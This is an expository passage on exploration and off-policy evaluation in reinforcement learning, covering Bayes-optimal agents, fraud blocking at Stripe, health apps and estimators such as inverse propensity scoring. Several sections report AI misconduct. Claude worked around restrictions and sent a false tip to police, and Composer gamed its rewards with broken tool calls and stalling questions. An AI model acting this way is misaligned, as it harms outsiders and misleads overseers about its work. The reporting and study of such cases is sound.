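An agent can use prior knowledge by assigning a probability to each possible environment and choosing the policy with the highest expected reward. This Bayes-optimal agent explores only if it expects the information to gain more reward than exploring loses. It has no separate exploration rule and may stop exploring for good.

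Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each step i = 0, 1, 2, …, so the probability that it gives 1 from the beginning is 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are weighted averages of future rewards.

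If the agent always takes the safe action, its value is 0.5. Suppose that it instead tries the other action once, at step 0, and keeps to it only if it pays. With probability 0.25 it gets 1 forever. Otherwise it gets 0 once and 0.5 afterwards, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The trial is therefore worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

which is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore.

Now suppose that the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Even if the action were sure to be paying by the next trial in all the remaining cases, that trial would be worth at most

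(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

This is less than 0.5, and the agent never tries the action again. If the action starts yielding reward at step 150, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on. The agent's decision already accounted for this risk, using an estimated chance of about 1% that the action would ever yield reward.

The agent in this example risks only one step's reward. But a Bayes-optimal agent can also take large risks when an untried action might be fatal. Suppose the action either gives a reward of 1 at every step forever or leads to a trap the agent can never leave, while the alternative gives a certain 0.5 at every step forever. If the trap's reward is 0, the agent takes the action whenever it thinks the chance of the trap is below 50%. If the trap's reward is −30 at every step, as in the grid experiment, that chance must be below 1.6%. The agent's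 caution therefore depends on both how likely it thinks the trap is and how low the designer set the trap's reward.

The agent's initial probabilities matter just as much. Cohen pointed out in the discussion of his post that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some set of initial beliefs, so knowing that an agent is Bayes-optimal tells us little about how much it will explore. *Musings on Exploration* describes an extreme case in which an agent starts out nearly certain that any departure from one particular sequence of actions leads to hell. The agent follows that sequence forever, so it never collects the evidence that could change its beliefs. Forced exploration would correct this error, but it would also lead the agent into any real traps.

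The commenter on *Musings on Exploration* observed that whether an environment contains a trap can depend on how one describes one's uncertainty. Suppose one action leads to heaven with probability 70% and another with probability 50%, and each otherwise leads to hell. An agent that treats these probabilities as chance takes the first action and has made no mistake, even if it ends up in hell. But if it treats them as uncertainty about which of several fixed worlds it is in, then in some of those worlds the first action is a trap that it could not have discovered in time. The commenter concluded that nobody can design an agent that is almost certain to deal with every trap, and that a sensible aim is an agent that acts optimally given its designers' beliefs. Such an agent's policy is still hard to compute, and the commenter noted that Thompson sampling is practical in problems where finding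 the Bayes-optimal policy apparently is not.

### Whether agents would remove their own exploration steps

An agent that can change its own program might delete its forced exploration rule because the rule is so dangerous. *Musings on Exploration* predicts that any agent with an exploration step would do this "as it grew up". Its clearest example is AIXI, an idealised Bayes-optimal agent that considers every computable environment. At any moment, AIXI expects more reward from its own policy than from the same policy with random actions mixed in, so it would regard an exploration step as a defect.

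A commenter replied that an agent would keep the step if it was useful and the agent could recognise this. The main example was the "chicken rule", which makes an agent that reasons by logical proof take any action it can prove it won't take. Without such a rule, the agent can prove false-sounding statements about the actions it rejects, as in the 5-and-10 problem. The agent never has to take an action because of the rule, although it cannot know this. It has a reason to keep the rule because deleting it would remove its ability to reason about the alternatives. The commenter thought that an agent might keep the rule in general but decide not to use it in cases like Troll Bridge, where exploring causes the explosion.

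The commenter acknowledged that it is unclear how far this carries over to random exploration. Arguments about which rules a self-modifying agent would keep rely heavily on Löb's theorem, and the theorem fails if one replaces "the agent can prove it" with "the agent gives it a probability of at least 95%".

Whether an agent would keep forced exploration depends largely on whether it takes its own ignorance into account. The greedy agent that estimates action B at 0 after one failure expects every forced trial of B to lose 0.5, so it would delete the rule that could have corrected its estimate. An agent that knows its estimate rests on a single try can see that another try may be worth making, but it can then make that try by choice and has little use for a random rule. The agents most likely to remove forced exploration for bad reasons are therefore those that most need it. The chicken rule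 is harder to replace, because without it the agent has no sound way to compare its options.

Even if the prediction is right, it offers little protection, because an agent would have to understand its own program before it could remove the rule. A decaying schedule makes it take many of its risks long before that.

### Smaller costs and the people who bear them

In practice, most forced trials risk something less than catastrophe, and the loss often falls on someone other than the agent. The convergence theorem's assumption that there are no traps can therefore hold even when some trials do irreversible harm. For example, an agent might assign one of two treatments to each new patient. A patient may die from the worse treatment, but the agent then sees the next patient as before, so it is never trapped.

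Such trials can still be worth making. If A and B in the earlier two-action example were treatments that cure 50% and 70% of patients, the tuned schedule of 300/n would lose about 270 recoveries over a million patients, while a hospital that settled on A for good would lose 200,000. The trap argument counts against exploration when one trial can end everything, but here the loss from each trial is small compared with what the agent learns.

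The 270 lost recoveries are concentrated among the early patients, because the first 10,000 of the million receive about half of all the random assignments. Later patients get most of the benefit of exploration. A constant exploration rate would spread the losses evenly but make the total much larger.

Some harms never appear in the agent's rewards. If a company rewards a delivery robot only for speed, and a random trial takes it on a shortcut across someone's garden, the robot records a success. It may then choose that route every day, and the damage would no longer depend on the exploration rate.

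Harm to outsiders can also take a long time to discover. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how its model Claude took actions on live websites that it should not have taken, with what the company calls minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one case Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, and that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. Police records showed the tip as spam. Claude took these actions while trying to carry out tasks, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping, so they were not forced exploration.

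A similar delay would matter a great deal for an agent that does explore at random. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions a day among five actions, with a constant exploration rate of 1%, and one of the non-greedy actions harms people who have no contact with the operator. The agent takes that action about 20 times a day. If the first complaint arrives after 80 days, the agent will have taken the action about 1,600 times.

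## How deployed systems ration random actions

An agent that picks uniformly at random from all its actions will eventually pick a disastrous one. People who run random trials with real money or real patients can limit this danger by rationing randomisation. They can cap the total loss they will accept, randomise mainly where the right choice is unclear, and rule out random choices that could do serious harm. If they also record the probability of each choice, they can correct for the uneven sampling afterwards.

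A GLIE schedule such as 0.5/n depends only on the number of visits to a state, so after the same number of visits it sets the same exploration rate for a choice between two greetings as for a choice between two drug doses. Rationed randomisation usually breaks both GLIE conditions, because its share of random actions need not fall to zero and the actions it rules out are never tried. The trap argument does not apply to an agent with no chance of taking a fatal action, but that agent also learns nothing about the action from experience.

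### How a fraud model spoils its own training data

Stripe processes online payments for businesses and blocks payments that look fraudulent. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, former Stripe engineer Michael Manapat explained how the company measured the accuracy of these decisions. A model gives each payment a fraud score of up to 100, and in the talk's example Stripe blocks payments that score above 50. Stripe learns that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it, which can take two months. A blocked payment never leads to a dispute, so the company can't tell whether it was fraudulent.

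This also damages the data for the next model. In the example, engineers train a model on payments from the first nine months of 2013, check it on October's payments and start using it to block fraud at the end of the year. A year later they repeat the procedure with the same features and algorithm, and the new model does much worse. Manapat attributed this to the first model's effect on the data. It had blocked the fraud it recognised, so that fraud no longer appeared as fraud in the records. Manapat wrote in the abstract of a 2015 talk with the same title that a new model trained on the remaining data is biased towards the fraud that the old one missed. If the new model replaced the old one, more obvious fraud could get through again.

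### Letting through one blocked payment in twenty

The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would block. Manapat worked through an example with a million payments:

- 900,000 score below 50. Stripe allows them all, and 10,000 turn out to be fraudulent.
- 100,000 score above 50. Stripe lets through 5,000 of them, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent.

Of the 5,000 flagged payments that Stripe let through, 4,000 were fraudulent, so the model's precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 4,000/5,000 = 0.8. Its recall is the share of all fraudulent payments that it flags. Each flagged payment that Stripe let through represents 20 flagged payments, so about 4,000 × 20 = 80,000 flagged payments are fraudulent. The model missed another 10,000 fraudulent payments, so its recall is 80,000/90,000, or about 0.89. The engineers also give each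 of the 5,000 payments a weight of 20 when they train the next model.

Manapat called these numbers fake, and fraud is much rarer than 9% of payments. Stripe's *How we built it* puts it at about one in 1,000. If a model flagged 1,000 payments out of a million, a 5% sample of those would contain only 50. A measured precision of 0.8 would have a margin of error of about 0.11, compared with 0.01 in Manapat's example. Stripe handles enough payments to collect a larger sample, but a single shop might need years to do so.

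In the example, the sample lets through 4,000 fraudulent payments that the model would have stopped. It also allows 1,000 honest customers to pay.

### A budget for deliberate losses

With a uniform 5% pass rate, much of this money is spent on payments whose outcome is hardly in doubt. A payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent if the model is reasonably good, while one with a score of 51 could easily be legitimate. Manapat therefore recommended a pass rate that falls as the score rises. His example rates are 30% at a score of 55, 20% at 65, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100.

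He imagined a risk team that allows $10,000 of deliberate fraud a month. If each fraudulent payment costs $100, the budget covers 100 of them. Near the threshold, where perhaps half of the payments are fraudulent, the team sees about 200 outcomes before the budget runs out. Near the top of the scale, where 99% might be fraudulent, it sees about 101, and nearly all of them confirm the model's prediction.

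Since the pass rate now varies, the system has to log it for every payment, along with the score, the model's original decision and what Stripe did. A payment that had a probability p of going through counts as 1/p payments. Manapat illustrated this with four payments whose outcomes Stripe could observe:

| Score | Probability of going through | Fraudulent? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | no | 1 |
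| 45 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | no | 4 |
| 65 | 0.2 | yes | 5 |

With the threshold at 50, the flagged payments have a total weight of 9, and fraud accounts for 5 of it, so the precision is 0.56. All the fraud together weighs 6, so the recall is 0.83. The same four rows give estimates for thresholds that Stripe has never used. At 62, the precision would be 1 and the recall still 0.83. At 40, the precision would be 0.6 and the recall 1. Four payments are far too few to rely on, but with millions, the engineers can test any number of thresholds and new models on one log. An ordinary A/B test would need a separate group of live payments for each.

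When Stripe used this method to track precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, the estimates fluctuated. A payment that had a one in 10,000 chance of going through has a weight of 10,000, so a single one entering or leaving the window was enough to change the result. A flatter curve of pass rates gives steadier estimates but lets through more obvious fraud.

The method also assumes that payments are independent, but a fraudster whose card fails will often try it again. Manapat advised allowing or blocking all the attempts in a checkout session together. This also improves security, because if each attempt had a separate 5% chance of being allowed, a thief who tried ten times would have a 40% chance of getting through.

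### What Stripe discloses now

The talk is a historical account, and Stripe has since rebuilt its models, but it still experiments on live payments. According to *Transaction risk prevention*, a page in its current documentation, Stripe modifies the reported risk score for "a small subset of payments" to measure its models and collect data for new ones. The page doesn't give the size of the subset or how it depends on the score. It states that businesses are responsible for accepted payments that turn out to be fraudulent and mentions no exception for payments with a modified score, so businesses may bear some of the cost of these experiments.

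Random trials show how often a type of blocked payment is fraudulent, but not whether a particular blocked payment is. Stripe warns businesses wanting to override its blocks that they can't know which blocked charges would have been fraudulent.

Stripe also has more options than it did in Manapat's example. Its *Optimizing payments at scale* describes a contextual bandit, in which the agent receives information about the situation before it chooses. Besides blocking a payment, the system can show the customer a puzzle that filters out bots or ask the customer's bank for an identity check, and it picks the option with the highest expected profit. These intermediate options can make experiments cheaper. A payment that passes the identity check rarely leads to a fraud dispute, so the main risk of trying the check on a doubtful payment is that an honest customer gives up.

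### Health apps with a floor and a ceiling

In health research, patients bear the consequences of random actions, and researchers usually want to analyse the data long after the trial has ended. HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people with mildly raised blood pressure to walk more. Five times a day, it decides whether to send a suggestion suited to the user's current situation. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the app's second trial, which used a form of Thompson sampling, so the probability of sending a suggestion rose with the evidence that it would help. The designers kept this probability between 0.1 and 0.8.

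The limits are meant to keep later statistical analysis stable, because probabilities close to 0 or 1 give a few rare cases enormous weights, as happened at Stripe. They are also meant to stop the app from locking itself into one choice while people change. In the first trial, 37 adults received suggestions with a constant probability of 0.3, and the benefit of a suggestion faded over the 42 days.

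The second trial lasted 90 days, or 450 decisions per person. Regardless of the app's estimates, someone who was available every time would on average get a suggestion at least 45 times and no suggestion at least 90 times. If the app had used an exploration rate of 0.5/n instead, it would have been forced to try the action that looked worse fewer than two times on average.

The limits apply only when sending and not sending are both acceptable. If the sensors indicate that the participant may be driving, for example, the app sends nothing. *Did we personalize?* (2023), a later study of HeartSteps, marks all the moments when sending nothing is the only ethical or feasible option, and the algorithm makes no choice at those times.

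Exploration interrupts participants, and *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) points out that too many messages can burden them, dull their response and make them stop using the app. HeartSteps therefore tracks a "dosage" of recent messages. At each decision, the app reduces the previous dosage by 5%, then adds 1 if it has sent anything since the last decision. The algorithm uses the dosage to estimate how much another message would reduce later activity, and it is less likely to send a suggestion when the expected reduction is large.

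Oralytics applies a similar design to tooth brushing. Its algorithm decides twice a day whether to send a prompt. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) describes a rule that keeps the probability of sending one within fixed bounds so that researchers can analyse the data after the study. Its simulations used bounds of 0.1 and 0.9.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on the trial, in which 79 dental patients in Los Angeles took part for 70 days each. The plan allowed for software failures. If the system couldn't work out a schedule of prompts, it sent each one with a probability of 0.5. This fallback was used on three days. Sending nothing on those days would have been simpler, but randomizing with a known probability still allowed a comparison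 between sending a prompt and not sending one.

To check whether the algorithm had learned anything, the researchers then simulated the trial 500 times for each of 16 situations, with prompts having no effect in that situation, and compared the results with the real trial. The algorithm had learned that prompts help in the evening when someone has been brushing poorly, has had few prompts and didn't open the app the day before. It had also learned that they don't help in the morning when someone is already brushing almost ideally, has had more prompts and did open the app. In a third situation, a morning after poor brushing and a fair number of prompts, the algorithm's confidence that prompts work rose, but it rose in much the same way in simulations where they had no effect. The usable data covered 72 people and about 10,000 decisions, so even constant randomisation on this scale left some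 estimates uncertain.

Other researchers can reuse such data if the records match what happened. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) reused the Oralytics data but had to exclude ten participants because faulty synchronisation caused some messages to arrive outside their 70 days.

### Random tax audits

A tax authority has a limited number of auditors, so each random audit takes the place of a targeted one. The US Internal Revenue Service needs both kinds. Targeted audits recover more money but reveal little about people whose returns look unremarkable. The agency also has to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, and a sample of suspicious returns would make the gap look far too large.

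Suppose the agency can carry out 10,000 audits, and a targeted audit recovers $5,000 on average while a random one recovers $1,000. Making 1,000 of the audits random would reduce the expected total from $50 million to $46 million. It would also put some honest taxpayers through an audit whose returns gave no reason for one.

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Peter Henderson and colleagues, who worked with the agency, proposed combining the two programmes. Their method selects returns at random, with a probability that rises with the predicted underpayment. Because these probabilities are known, an audit of a suspicious return can also count towards the estimate of the tax gap, with a smaller weight. On real audit data, the method gave unbiased estimates and recovered about as much money as the baseline methods. The selection probability rises with suspicion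 because the agency recovers the most from the most suspicious returns, whereas Stripe's pass rate falls with suspicion because, among the payments it would otherwise block, it loses the least by letting through the least suspicious.

### Variation from a model's own sampling

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, Composer, and trains the agent on how its users respond. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, and deploys the new version if it passes a set of tests. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%.

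Neither this account nor Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions an exploration rate or a lower bound on the probability of any action. The variation comes from the model, which draws each action at random from the probabilities it has learned. Given the same request, it may search the code first one time and start editing the next, and training then favours whatever earned more reward. This random sampling loses little reward, because the model mostly takes actions that already have a high probability. But it tries an approach with a probability of one in a million only about once in a million attempts, and training can lower that probability further.

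Cursor saw this kind of narrowing while training Composer 2 in simulated coding sessions, when the model began using only the terminal and ignoring its other tools. Cursor adds extra rewards when such habits appear. Several researchers have argued that reinforcement learning generally makes language models pick known solutions more reliably but reduces the variety of their answers. To check for this effect, Cursor measured both the average and the best of several attempts at each task. Both improved, which suggests that the model had not simply become more repetitive.

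Composer's users bear the cost of its bad attempts, although they can reject an edit they dislike. They also provide a check that simulations lack, since they complain when a high-scoring answer doesn't help them. Even so, Composer found two ways to game its rewards:

- Cursor used to discard examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then escaped the negative reward. Cursor now counts these examples as failures.
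- Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since code it hadn't written could not count against it. The share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply, but Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward.

Both cases have the same gap in the data as Stripe's blocked payments. The system received no bad result from a certain kind of action and treated the missing result as harmless. At Stripe the gap was a side effect of blocking, whereas Composer learned to take actions that produced it. A random trial would not have filled the gap, because Composer was already taking these actions often, so Cursor had to change how it scored them.

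### How well language-model agents explore unprompted

A language-model agent can also choose to explore without a rule that randomizes its actions. In 2026 measurements, many models did this poorly without help, which fits the early lock-in that Choi and colleagues observed.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, had 13 models search a grid for hidden tasks and complete them in the right order. The tasks had meaningless names, so general knowledge didn't help. If none of the tasks found so far is ready to complete, the agent has to look for new cells. A step counts as an exploration error if it brings the agent no closer to any unseen cell, or if the agent keeps circling through places it already knows. The logarithm of a model's exploration error accounted for about 95% of the variation in success rates between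 models. The figure was below 1% for the corresponding error in using what the agent had already found. The task explains part of this difference, since an agent can't finish without finding the hidden tasks.

The best models succeeded every time. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to head straight for the goal once it had enough information, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept visiting new cells along the way. A test that counted only successes would score both equally, but Gemini would have more information about the map if the goal moved.

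Weaker models improved a great deal with simple help. Adding a sentence that told GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%, while a sentence favouring the use of known information lowered it to 50%. With an organised record of what it had seen and done, the model succeeded 93% of the time, which suggests that it had explored poorly largely because it lost track of where it had been.

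Training an agent to complete tasks can make it explore less. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), models explored an environment without a task. The small model Qwen3-4B found an average of 28.5% of the important places, objects and states, but only 18.8% after reinforcement learning on tasks. *Failing to Explore* (2026) compared models with simple programs that first explore and then use the best option they have found. The programs did better on every task and with every limit on tries. When searching for the highest point of a hidden landscape, one model often settled early on a local peak and spent most of its remaining tries near it.

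An agent can also use its trials to reduce the wrong kind of uncertainty. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy measurements to find the best candidate in simulated laboratory experiments. Three models used most of their measurements to re-test candidates. On an artificial landscape, another relied too much on single readings, and all five chose worse candidates than a basic scripted strategy did. The models that re-tested too much lacked ideas for new candidates. When given a list of untried candidates, they re-tested less, and two of them made much better choices on real protein data.

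Newer models may explore better than these, but exploring by judgement leaves a different kind of record from Stripe's. Park and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, where a model almost always takes its most likely option. Even if such an agent explores sensibly, its log doesn't include a known probability that it would have acted differently, so an engineer can't reweight the results as Manapat did.

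## Estimating a new policy from logs that contain recorded randomness

Stripe's engineers could test new fraud thresholds on old payments because the system had recorded how likely each payment was to go through. Off-policy evaluation applies this idea to decisions in general. It uses records from one policy, the logging policy, to estimate how much reward another policy, the target policy, would get. The target policy doesn't have to be run, but the logging policy must have been partly random, and most methods work best if the records include its propensities, the probabilities with which it chose the logged actions.

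### Inverse propensity scoring

Each record holds a situation x, the action a, the reward r and the propensity π₀(a|x), which is the probability that the logging policy would choose a in x. The target policy would choose it with probability π(a|x). Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) gives each record the weight w = π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) and averages the weighted rewards over all n records:

V_IPS = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ

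If the target policy would take an action four times as often as the logging policy did, each record of that action counts four times.

To see why this works, let μ(x, a) be the mean reward of action a in situation x. The expected weighted reward in x is

Σ_a π₀(a|x) × [π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] × μ(x, a) = Σ_a π(a|x) μ(x, a).

The propensities cancel, so the right-hand side is the target policy's average reward in x, and IPS is unbiased. The cancellation requires support, meaning that the logging policy has some chance of taking every action the target policy might take. Without support, the estimate omits the rewards of actions the logging policy never takes, however long the log is, as Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*.

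The weakness of IPS is its variance. As Stripe found, a few records with very small propensities can dominate the estimate.

### Adding a model of the rewards

In the direct method, an engineer fits a model q(x, a) that predicts the reward of each action in each situation, then averages its predictions for the actions that the target policy would take. This method uses no weights. The estimate varies little from one log to another, but it is biased if the model has the wrong form.

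The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's predictions and uses the log to correct them:

V_DR = (1/n) Σ [q(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ(rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

Here q(x, π) is the model's average prediction for the target policy's actions in x. If the propensities are right, the weighted prediction errors average to the amount by which the model is wrong, so adding them removes its bias. If the model is right, its prediction errors average to zero whatever the weights. The estimate is therefore unbiased if either the propensities or the model is right, provided the engineer fits the model on separate data.

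Suppose an app sends patients message A or message B, and the reward is 1 if the patient replies. The app sends B with probability 0.2 in the morning and 0.5 in the evening. The target policy always sends B, and a model predicts that patients will reply to B 30% of the time in the morning and 60% in the evening.

| Time | Message | Propensity | Reply | Weight | IPS term | Direct term | Doubly robust term |
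|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| morning | A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| morning | B | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 5 × 0.7 = 3.8 |
| morning | A | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| evening | B | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.4 |
| evening | B | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.6 |
| evening | A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | | | | | 1.17 | 0.45 | 0.97 |

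The IPS estimate is above 1, which is impossible for a reply rate. A single morning reply accounts for 5 of the 7 points in its total. The doubly robust estimate is also high, because B did better in this log than the model predicted. Six records are far too few for any of these methods to be reliable, but they show where each estimate comes from.

With more data, a good model gives the doubly robust estimate much lower variance than IPS. If B has a propensity of 0.2 and a true reply rate of 0.8, each IPS term has a variance of 0.8/0.2 − 0.8² = 3.36. With an accurate model, the doubly robust estimate gives a large weight only to the unpredictable part of the reward, so the variance of each term falls to 0.16/0.2 = 0.8.

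Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, compared the three methods on simulated logs of 1,000 decisions. With a correct model, the root mean squared error over 20 logs was 0.099 for IPS, 0.056 for the direct method and 0.065 for the doubly robust estimate. Rawat then used a model that ignored how the action's effect depends on the situation. The direct method's error rose to 0.093, most of it bias, while the doubly robust error rose only to 0.076 and its bias stayed close to zero.

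### Clipping and self-normalisation

Clipping also makes IPS steadier but adds some bias. It replaces every weight above a chosen limit with that limit. In the example, a limit of 3 lowers the estimate from 1.17 to 5/6, or 0.83. When rewards can't be negative, clipping can only lower the estimate, because it discards part of the reward from rarely tried actions. A lower limit reduces variance further but adds more bias.

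Self-normalisation divides the sum of the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. On average the two divisors are equal, but in this log of 6 records the weights add up to 9, because the app happened to send B more often than its propensities implied. Dividing by 9 gives 0.78. A self-normalised estimate cannot exceed the highest reward in the log. It has a small bias because the denominator also depends on chance, but the bias disappears as the log grows.

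### What a decaying schedule does to the estimate

A decaying schedule makes the weights grow without limit. Suppose an agent has m actions and explores at rate c/n on its n-th visit to a state. An action that is never greedy then has propensity c/(mn), and a trial of it has weight mn/c. With mean reward μ, the n-th term in the IPS average has variance E[r²]mn/c − μ². Adding these up over N visits and dividing by N² gives

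Var = E[r²] × m(N + 1)/(2cN) − μ²/N.

As N grows, this tends to E[r²]m/(2c), not to zero. The GLIE guarantee still holds and the agent tries the action infinitely often, but the plain IPS estimate of the action's value does not converge.

In the earlier example with five actions and an exploration rate of 0.5/n, suppose the action's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The variance of the estimate tends to 2.5, so its standard error is about 1.6, although the quantity being estimated must lie between 0 and 1. After a million visits, the estimate is below 0.1 in about four runs out of five. In the others, a single late success can raise the estimate by as much as 10. The estimate is unbiased, but almost no single run gives a useful answer.

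A slower schedule solves the problem. If the propensity is Cn^(−α), the variance is roughly

E[r²] × N^(α−1) / (C(1 + α)),

which falls to zero for any α below 1. The table gives the standard error after a million visits for the same action under three schedules. The last two columns show what better averaging can achieve.

| Exploration rate | Plain IPS | Each term also weighted by its propensity | The same, with an accurate reward model |
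|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/n | 1.58 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 0.5/√n | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 throughout | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

Plain IPS weights every visit equally, although a visit with a tiny propensity provides very little information about the action. Weighting each term by its propensity corrects this, and is equivalent to dividing the action's total reward by its expected number of trials under the schedule. With this weighting, the error shrinks under the 0.5/n schedule, but very slowly, because the schedule produces few trials and no formula can compensate for that.

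### Reweighting when the propensities depend on the results

These calculations assume that the propensities are fixed in advance, but in a real agent they depend on earlier rewards, which biases ordinary averages downward. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) show in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* that IPS avoids this bias. Given the earlier results, the next propensity is fixed, so the next weighted reward has the right expected value. Dividing by the total number of steps keeps the average unbiased because that total doesn't depend on chance, whereas the number of times the agent tried the action does.

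Confidence intervals are harder to construct. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two equally good actions whose rewards have mean 0 and variance 1. An experimenter assigns them evenly for the first half of a trial, then assigns whichever looks better 90% of the time. In the second half, each of an action's IPS terms has a variance of 1.1 if the action looked better at half-time and 10 if it looked worse. The estimate is therefore much more precise in some trials than in others, and its errors don't follow the bell curve that ordinary confidence intervals assume, even in a trial of a million steps.

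Their remedy gives each term an extra weight that depends only on what happened before that step. In the simplest version, it is proportional to the square root of the propensity. Every term then adds the same amount of variance, whether the action had looked good or bad, and the errors approach a bell curve. A more elaborate version also uses a forecast of how the propensity will change, which brings the weights closer to those that minimise variance. Both versions include a running estimate of the reward, as in the doubly robust method.

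Hadad and colleagues tested these methods with three actions and up to 100,000 steps. The agent used Thompson sampling, and no propensity could fall below t^(−0.7)/3 at step t. When the gaps between the actions were large, the worst action was tried only about 50 times, yet the reweighted intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Without reweighting, the estimates were unbiased but very imprecise. The ordinary average often had a smaller error than the alternatives, but its standard confidence intervals missed the true value far too often when the actions were equally or almost equally good.

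The guarantee for these weights requires that the propensity never fall below Ct^(−α), for some constant C above zero and some α below 1. An exploration rate of 0.5/√n meets this condition, but 0.5/n decays slightly too fast. An engineer who wants to analyse the log therefore has a reason to explore more than the lowest-regret schedules do. The guarantee also assumes that the people or situations in the trial are drawn from the same distribution. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) instead treats each participant's possible outcomes as fixed and only the assignment as random, and derives guarantees for both the IPS and the doubly robust estimates.

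### Sequences of decisions

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, the weight for the whole run is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose the target policy takes one particular action at each of ten steps, and each of those actions has propensity 0.05. A run that matches at every step has a weight of 20^10, or about 10^13, and only about one run in 10^13 matches. A log of a million runs almost certainly contains no matching run, and the IPS estimate is then 0.

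Even when the logged choices are often random, a single run can determine the whole estimate. Rawat works through a log of twelve runs in which a fair coin toss decides, under the logging policy, whether a firm keeps or replaces an engine at each of four steps. Only one run matches the target policy at all four steps. It has a weight of 16 and is the only run that contributes to the estimate, which is 2.97, while the true value is 2.05. Self-normalisation gives 2.22, which is that run's result.

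One improvement is to weight each reward only by the steps up to that point, since later actions can't affect earlier rewards. In the ten-step example, a reward at step 3 gets a weight of 20³ = 8,000 instead of about 10^13, but rewards near the end of a run still get enormous weights. Like ordinary IPS, this per-step weighting requires support and correct propensities but no assumptions about how the environment works.

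Under the stronger assumption that the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next, the product is unnecessary, because it doesn't matter how the agent reached that state. The engineer can instead weight each record by how much more often the target policy would be in that state at that step than the logging policy was, times the weight for the action taken there. The target policy has never run, so the engineer estimates these state-distribution ratios by starting from the initial states and using the log to work out, step by step, where the target policy would lead.

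Rawat calculated what this saves in a simulated home-visit programme, where the state is one of five levels of family functioning.

| Steps per run | Variance of the whole-run weight | Variance of the state-distribution ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 256 | 1.27 |
| 32 | 73,000 | 2.92 |
| 64 | 5.8 billion | 6.28 |

A log may not show how much the whole-run weights vary. When Rawat estimated their variance from 100,000 simulated runs, the estimate for 64 steps was lower than the one for 32, because the runs with the largest weights were too rare to appear.

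Fitted Q evaluation uses no weights. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes it as the most straightforward way to evaluate a policy without modelling the environment itself. For a run of fixed length, it works backwards:

1. Fit a model that predicts the reward at the last step from the state and the action.
2. For the step before, fit a model that predicts the reward plus the value that the last-step model gives to the target policy's next action.
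3. Continue to the first step, then average the predictions for the target policy's first actions.

The method doesn't need recorded propensities, but the log must contain the target policy's actions in the states that policy would reach. It also assumes that the state contains everything relevant and that the models can represent the true values. An error in one model carries over to all earlier steps.

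Engineers can also combine weights with fitted values by applying the doubly robust correction at every step. Thomas and Brunskill extended this approach in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* by blending weighted estimates with a model's predictions. They report mean squared errors often orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier methods.

### How the estimators compare in tests

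Rawat ran seven estimators on the home-visit problem. The logging policy added a visit with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on need. The target policy added one with probability 0.9 at the two highest levels of need and 0.1 at the others. The table shows the typical error over 500 simulated logs, and the last column gives that error as a share of the true value.

| Method | Error with 16 steps and 2,000 runs | Relative error with 64 steps and 500 runs |
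|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.11 | 3% |
| State-distribution ratios | 0.21 | 13% |
| Doubly robust, self-normalised | 0.34 | 21% |
| Doubly robust | 0.37 | 124% |
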